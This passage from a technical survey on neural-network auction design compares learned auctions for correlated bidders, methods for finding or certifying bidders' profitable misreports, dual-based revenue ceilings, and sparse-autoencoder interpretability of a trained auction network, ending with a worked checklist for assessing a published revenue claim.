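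The tests on real data are weaker evidence than the 22 percent gap suggests. The eBay data consist of 13 auctions of handheld computers in which the same two people bid. With so few observations, one person's bid nearly reveals the other's, and the revenue figures come from the same 13 auctions that defined the distribution. The electricity data contain 744 auctions, but the bids are producers' offers to supply power, so they are asking prices instead of buyers' values. The largest set has 5,711 auctions for the right to build blocks on the Ethereum network. In those auctions, the second-price auction fell about 8 percent short of the ceiling and the imitation network fell 0.6 percent short. None of these tests measures how the auction would do on future bids.

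### Scores that keep the auction truthful by design

Huo, Zheng and Wu (2025), in *Learning Optimal Auctions with Correlated Value Distributions*, avoid the need for a check. They extend MyersonNet, which scores each bidder from that bidder's own bid, by letting every score depend on all the bids:

r_i(b) = min_k max_j (w_kj·b_i − g_kj·b_−i + c_kj), with w_kj > 0 and g_kj ≥ 0.

Here b_−i is the list of the other bids, and g_kj has one weight for each. A higher bid raises the bidder's own score and never raises a rival's, so a winner who bids more still wins. The network also learns a score for the seller keeping the item, which never rises with any bid. Because all the scores are piecewise linear, a formula gives the winner's price and training needs no search.

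An earlier version, *Learning Optimal Deterministic Auctions with Correlated Valuation Distributions* (Huo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), reports revenue for several mixtures of correlated normal distributions. With five bidders, the network earned 0.831, compared with 0.814 for MyersonNet and 0.785 for a second-price auction. For two bidders, the 2025 version nearly matched the optimal allocation from a linear program. For larger auctions, Huo and colleagues compared it only with other auctions, including the original RegretNet, whose revenue does not come from a truthful auction.

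Guo, Liu and Conitzer argue that scores of this kind rule out some good auctions. In their example, bidders 1 and 2 have values of either 1 and 0 or 0.5 and a tiny ε, with equal probability. The seller should charge bidder 1 a price of 1 if bidder 2 reports 0, and 0.5 if bidder 2 reports ε, which earns 0.75 on average. In MyersonNet, a higher bid from bidder 2 can never lower bidder 1's price, so the seller earns at most about 0.5 on average.

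But the full design of Huo and colleagues can handle this example, because its learned score for keeping the item can fall when bidder 2 bids more. If bidder 1's score is b_1 and the score for keeping the item is 1 − b_2/(2ε), bidder 1's price is 1 or 0.5, as required. The example is a counterexample only to a version without that learned score.

The full design can fail with only three bidders. Suppose one of A, B and C, chosen at random, values the item at 9 or 14 with equal probability, and the other two value it at 8. The seller's best plan is to offer the item to the chosen bidder for 14 and, if they refuse, sell it to one of the others for 8. This earns 11 on average.

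The choice of the second buyer is constrained. If A bought when B reported 9, and B bought when A reported 9, both would have to win when both reported 9. The second buyers must therefore form a circle, for example with A buying when B reports 9, B when C does, and C when A does. This auction is truthful, but no scores of the required kind can produce it:

1. At reports of (8, 9, 8), A's score must exceed B's.
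2. At (8, 8, 9), B has bid less and C more, so B's score is no higher than before, and it must exceed C's.
3. At (9, 8, 8), C has bid less and A more, so C's score is no higher than before, and it must exceed A's.
4. Back at (8, 9, 8), A has bid less and B more, so A's score is no higher than in step 3. It would have to be lower than itself.

A circle in the other direction fails in the same way. The best auction possible with such scores earns 31/3, or about 10.33, a loss of 6 percent. Huo and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot represent every truthful auction, though they found it hard to say which ones it leaves out.

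No one has yet compared the two approaches directly. Guo, Liu and Conitzer trained their own min-max networks for five bidders, but even their best result fell 3.4 percent short of the ceiling, a larger shortfall than that of a second-price auction with a reserve. Their description of those networks includes no learned score for keeping the item, however, so the result is little evidence about the design of Huo and colleagues.

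Affine maximizer auctions are similarly limited, because the price they charge for a single item never falls when a rival bids more. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and the other's is 1 minus that value. The ideal price for each bidder is then 1 minus the rival's report, which does fall as the rival bids more. *Enhancing Affine Maximizer Auctions with Correlation-Aware Payment* (2026) adds a payment for each bidder that depends only on the other bidders' reports. As with Crémer and McLean's fees, bidders still have no reason to lie, but some can lose by taking part. Training keeps these losses small but doesn't rule them out.

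## Checking a learned auction's incentives and revenue

Papers on learned auctions usually report average revenue and average regret. Both come from simulation, and neither proves that an auction is truthful or close to optimal. A seller can check further in this order:

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Search for profitable lies | Regret is at least as large as the gains found | That no larger gain exists |
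| Solve exactly for the best lie at sampled profiles | The true regret at those profiles | The regret at other profiles |
| Compare revenue with a dual bound | How far a truthful auction can be from the optimum; that an auction earning more than the bound is not truthful | That an auction earning less than the bound is truthful |
| Examine the network's internal features | Which internal quantities affect the outcome | Any guarantee about incentives or revenue |

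If the auction is truthful by construction, as RochetNet and affine maximizers are, she can start with the third check.

### Searching for profitable lies

A gradient search returns a false report and the bidder's gain from it. The bidder could make that gain, so regret is at least that large. But the search can miss a larger gain because it follows only a few paths through the possible reports.

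Suppose a network sells ten items as a bundle for 3, but gives the bundle away if every reported value is below 0.3. A bidder who values each item at 0.5 would save 3 by lying. Small changes in the report don't affect the price, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search that starts at the truthful report never moves. A random starting point has all ten values below 0.3 with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Even with 1,000 random starts, the search would find the lie less than 1 percent of the time.

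You et al. propose a quick test of a published regret figure. For each item in turn, the seller tries 1,000 reports while keeping all other reports truthful. With ten items, this takes 10,000 trials per bidder and profile, compared with 10³⁰ for every combination. The largest gain is a lower bound on regret, so a published figure below it must be too low. Adding up the best single-item gains gives a rough estimate of regret but not an upper limit, because in the bundle example every single-item gain is zero even though regret is positive.

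For CITransNet, the stronger search that starts from these single-item lies raised measured average regret from 0.00011 to 0.00069 with two bidders and five items, and from 0.00024 to 0.00482 with three bidders and ten items. The second increase is about 20-fold, although You et al. call CITransNet's underestimate moderate.

### Solving for the best lie

*Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) replaced the search with an integer program. For one bidder and one profile, the solver finds the most profitable report and proves that no other report is better.

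The program has to reproduce the network exactly. As in the monotonicity checks for single-item networks, a yes-or-no variable δ describes each hidden unit. If the unit's weighted input s always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·δ, y ≤ s − l·(1 − δ).

Setting δ = 1 makes a unit active and forces y = s, while setting δ = 0 makes it inactive and forces y = 0. The solver therefore has to consider the possible combinations of active and inactive units, which makes large networks slow to certify. Curry and colleagues trained some networks to keep more units always active or always inactive, since those units need no δ. This cut the average solution time for one bidder and two items from 26 seconds to 7.

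RegretNet doesn't fit this format because its softmax is curved. Curry and colleagues replaced it with *sparsemax*, which is made of straight pieces. For two scores, sparsemax gives the higher one a probability of (1 + gap)/2, capped at 1, where gap is the difference between the scores.

RegretNet's payment rule causes another problem because it multiplies a fraction by the reported value of the allocation, and both depend on the unknown report. Curry and colleagues either used a solver that can handle such products or let the network set payments directly, with a penalty for charging bidders more than their allocation is worth. Direct payments simplify the program but don't guarantee individual rationality. About 5 percent of the tested profiles violated it, by at most 0.008.

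| Bidders and items | Payment rule | Seconds per certificate | Regret, gradient search | Regret, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Fraction of value | 7.2 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 1 bidder, 2 items | Direct | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.011 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Fraction of value | 5.8 | 0.008 | 0.013 |
| 2 bidders, 2 items | Direct | 5.5 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | Direct | 5.0 | not reported | 0.021 |
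| 2 bidders, 3 items | Direct | 161 | not reported | 0.034 |
| 3 bidders, 3 items | Direct | 72 | not reported | 0.024 |

In the two-item auctions with one or two bidders, the average regret found by gradient search was between 53 and 84 percent of the average certified regret. The comparison is approximate because the two averages used different random profiles. All figures are averages, and those for two bidders and two items are for the first bidder.

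The largest auction tested had three bidders and three items. Adding items makes the program harder because it adds unknown reports, but each certificate concerns only one bidder, however many rivals there are. With two bidders and three items, certifying one bidder at 1,000 profiles would take about 45 hours.

A certificate covers only one profile, so conclusions about the whole auction remain statistical. If 1,000 random profiles all have a regret below 0.01, the seller can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of all profiles exceed that level. She still doesn't know how much a bidder could gain at the exceptions. In the tests by Curry and colleagues, average regret was about 0.01, but a few profiles had a regret of about 0.1.

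*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that progress has been limited because truthfulness must hold for every report in a continuous range. The single-item networks in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* are small enough for integer programs to check monotonicity at all bids at once. That paper also suggests checking other mechanisms, including ones written as ordinary code, by training a small network to imitate the mechanism and then verifying the network. The proof covers only the network, so the seller would have to run it instead of the original mechanism.

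*Statistically Truthful Auctions via Acceptance Rule* (2024) introduces ConfRegretNet, which adds a model that predicts regret from the bids and is meant to keep the maximum regret at a level the designer requests. Its revenue was competitive with RegretNet's in auctions with up to three bidders and five items. A statistical guarantee of this kind depends on accurate regret measurements, which may be too low if they come from a gradient search.

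### A revenue ceiling from a neural network

If an auction is exactly truthful and individually rational, its simulated revenue is a lower bound on the optimal revenue, apart from sampling error. To limit how much more another auction could earn, the seller needs an upper bound from the dual problem. Any balanced flow of multipliers gives such a bound, and Jiang and colleagues designed a network whose flows always balance, up to rounding error.

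For each bidder and each list of the rivals' values, the method works as follows:

1. For every type t on a grid, the network outputs the share Π(t, t′) of t's flow that goes to each type t′. The rest goes to the exit, which always gets at least a small minimum share.
2. The total flow μ(t) through each type is its own probability plus what it receives from other types. In matrix form, with ν for the list of probabilities, μ = ν + Πᵀμ.
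3. Solving this equation gives the multipliers λ(t, t′) = μ(t)·Π(t, t′).
4. The multipliers determine the virtual values. The average of the highest positive virtual value for each item, added up over the items, is the revenue ceiling, and training lowers it.

The shares describe an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random walk that eventually reaches the exit and stays there. Because some flow leaves at every step, the equation has exactly one solution, with no negative entries. Even an untrained network therefore gives a valid upper bound, though it may be very high.

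Take one bidder and one item worth 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose an untrained network sends 80 percent of the flow at value 1 to value 1/2, and half of the flow at value 1/2 back to value 1. The total flows satisfy

μ(1) = 0.5 + 0.5·μ(1/2) and μ(1/2) = 0.5 + 0.8·μ(1),

so μ(1) = 1.25 and μ(1/2) = 1.5. The flow down is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and the flow back up is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The exit receives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1, as it should. The virtual values are

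- Φ(1) = 1 − (0.75/0.5)·(0.5 − 1) = 1.75;
- Φ(1/2) = 0.5 − (1/0.5)·(1 − 0.5) = −0.5.

The ceiling is 0.5 × 1.75 = 0.875, while the best achievable revenue is 0.5. Training would remove the flow from 1/2 back up to 1 and send nearly everything at value 1 down to 1/2. The virtual values would then approach 1 and 0, and the ceiling would approach 0.5.

### Lifting the ceiling to continuous values

This ceiling applies to bidders whose values lie on the grid. If values are continuous, Jiang and colleagues round each one up to the next grid point. Rounding up alone doesn't guarantee that the ceiling holds for the original values, because the optimal revenue from selling several items can fall when bidders' values rise.

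For uniform values, they close this gap by *lifting* the flow from the grid to the continuous range. Suppose the bidder's value is uniform on [0,1], and rounding it up gives 1/2 or 1. The flow from 1 to 1/2 becomes a flow from every value v above 1/2 to v − 1/2. Each jump keeps its length, so the virtual value at v is the grid's virtual value minus the amount by which v was rounded up. With the trained flow, the virtual value is v for values above 1/2 and v − 1/2 for values below. It is positive only in the upper half, which gives a ceiling of 3/8 on expected revenue, compared with the optimum of 1/4.

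A finer grid tightens both ceilings. With N evenly spaced levels, where N is even and each level sends all its flow to the next one down, the grid ceiling is 1/4 + 1/(2N) and the lifted ceiling is 1/4 + 1/(4N). With 100 levels, the lifted ceiling is 0.2525.

For other distributions, these point-to-point flows generally wouldn't balance, because the density varies within each grid cell. Jiang and colleagues instead spread the flow over each destination cell. This can shorten the jumps, so they add a correction to the grid ceiling:

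m·Δ·E[max_i α_i],

where m is the number of items, Δ is the grid spacing and α_i is the flow into bidder i's type from other types, divided by its probability.

In the one-item example with 100 levels, this correction is 0.495, almost twice the optimal revenue. A finer grid doesn't reduce it if the flow still moves one level at a time, because the flow passes through more levels. The proof that the correction vanishes keeps the minimum exit share fixed as the grid becomes finer, which limits the average number of jumps. Longer jumps reduce the correction but give looser virtual values, so a good ceiling requires a very fine grid.

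### How close learned auctions are to the optimum

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on problems with known optimal revenues. It matched Yao's optimal DSIC revenues to four decimal places in all seven two-level cases they tried. For one additive buyer and two items with values uniform on [0,1], a grid with 200 levels per item gave an upper bound of 0.552 on revenue, within 0.6 percent of the optimal 0.549.

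For two bidders and two uniform items, no exact solution is known. The ceiling fell steadily as the grid became finer:

| Levels per item | Grid ceiling | Lifted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.563 | 1.186 |
| 10 | 1.023 | 0.944 |
| 25 | 0.943 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 0.908 | 0.892 |

A linear program gave the exact optimum on the grid for up to 10 levels, and the network came within about 0.2 percent of it. With 12 or more levels, the linear program was too large to solve.

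| Uniform values | GemNet's revenue | Lifted ceiling | Gap | Revenue listed for RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 |

GemNet is exactly truthful, so the optimal revenue lies between its revenue and the ceiling. For two bidders, that gap is 0.016, and some of it probably comes from the grid. For one buyer and two items, a 50-level grid gave a ceiling of 0.558, which is 0.009 above the known optimum.

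Wang and colleagues report a revenue of 0.8979 for GemNet with two bidders and two items, the higher of its two published figures for that setting. This is also above the ceiling, so it can't be the average revenue of a truthful auction.

The revenue of 0.908 listed for RegretNet is also above the ceiling, so some bidders must be able to gain by lying. Lifting was necessary to show this, because the grid ceiling of 0.9082 is slightly above the listed revenue. With three bidders, the listed revenue is below the ceiling, but this doesn't show that the auction is truthful. For example, the networks that Curry and colleagues certified earned less than 0.892 from two bidders and two items, yet had an average regret of over 0.01.

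Jiang and colleagues also tested values with density 2(1 − v) on [0,1]. The ceilings were 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, and GemNet's revenues were 0.558 and 0.733. These ceilings are weaker evidence because they apply only to the grid and omit the correction. The density approaches zero at the top of the range, so the computation stops at 0.99 to avoid dividing by very small numbers.

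### Looking inside the network

*Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what a trained CITransNet represents internally. The study applied a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, to a CITransNet for two bidders and five items. For each bidder and item, the autoencoder converted the 64 numbers in one of CITransNet's layers into at most 32 active features out of 512. Replacing the original numbers with those reconstructed from the features barely changed CITransNet's allocations or payments.

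A language model then described each feature and linked it to an economic outcome, such as revenue or a bidder's utility. To test the descriptions, a separate run of the model used them to predict which new auctions would activate each feature. About half of the test auctions activated the feature in question. The model found 67 percent of these, and 63 percent of its positive predictions were correct. When the descriptions were shuffled between features, both figures were about 50 percent or lower, so the descriptions contain some information but are far from precise.

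The intervention test multiplied a feature's activity by 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A feature passed if its linked outcome moved in the predicted direction at every step and the overall trend was statistically significant. Of the 512 features, 165 (32 percent) passed. In two other auction settings, 21 and 28 percent passed. The test doesn't require a large effect. Among the 12 passing features that Kong and colleagues highlight, raising the multiplier by 1 changed the outcome by 0.0005 to 0.24 standard deviations.

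Strengthening 26 of the 165 features significantly raised measured regret, while strengthening 17 others lowered it. These measurements came from a gradient search with 200 steps of about 0.001, so each search could change a reported value by only about 0.2. CITransNet's original evaluation used the same number and size of steps and missed most of the regret. A drop in measured regret may therefore mean only that the remaining profitable lies became harder to find.

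To compare with Myerson's auction, Kong and colleagues trained a separate network to sell one item to two bidders with uniform values. One feature was almost inactive when Myerson's auction would keep the item. It scored 0.96 at distinguishing these cases from sales, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other features identified the auctions that each bidder should win, with scores of 0.91 and 0.93. Doubling the first feature brought the allocation closer to Myerson's, but by only 0.0014 on average.

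The evidence supports the claim that the network's features reflect whether a sale should take place and who should win. This is weaker than Kong and colleagues' conclusion that the network spontaneously encodes Myerson's reserve prices and winner boundaries, because any network that has learned a nearly optimal allocation must somehow distinguish when to sell and to whom. With uniform values, the seller in Myerson's auction keeps the item exactly when each bidder's value is below half of that bidder's maximum. A feature that tracked the higher of the two values, each as a share of its maximum, would therefore score a perfect 1 without representing virtual values.

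This method can help a designer find out why a network behaves oddly. Kong and colleagues examined an auction with almost no revenue and found strong activity in features linked to low revenue and low total value. They treat the lack of a sale as a flaw to correct, but optimal auctions also sometimes leave items unsold. Without a known optimum or a better truthful auction for comparison, the features can't show whether refusing to sell was a mistake.

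### A worked checklist

Take the claim that RegretNet earns 0.908 from two additive bidders and two items with uniform values, with a regret of about 0.001.

1. *Trace the figure.* Wang and colleagues' RegretNet results use whichever of RegretNet and RegretFormer did better. The 0.908 matches RegretFormer's revenue in the tests by Ivanov and colleagues, where RegretNet earned 0.889.
2. *Check whether truthfulness is built in.* RegretFormer only penalizes regret, so 0.908 is not a lower bound on the optimum.
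3. *Repeat the search for lies.* For RegretFormer with the same regret budget, You and colleagues' stronger search found an average regret of 0.0217, compared with 0.0006 from the original search.
4. *Certify sample profiles if possible.* Two items are few enough, but RegretFormer's attention layers use softmax and multiply quantities that depend on the unknown report. The integer program would need a modified network.
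5. *Compare the revenue with the ceiling.* The excess over 0.892 is 0.016, or about five standard errors if the test used 10,000 profiles, so chance is an unlikely explanation.
6. *Compare it with truthful auctions.* GemNet earns about 0.878, and selling the items separately earns 0.833. The best DSIC auction can therefore earn at most about 7 percent more than separate sale, not the 9 percent that 0.908 would imply.
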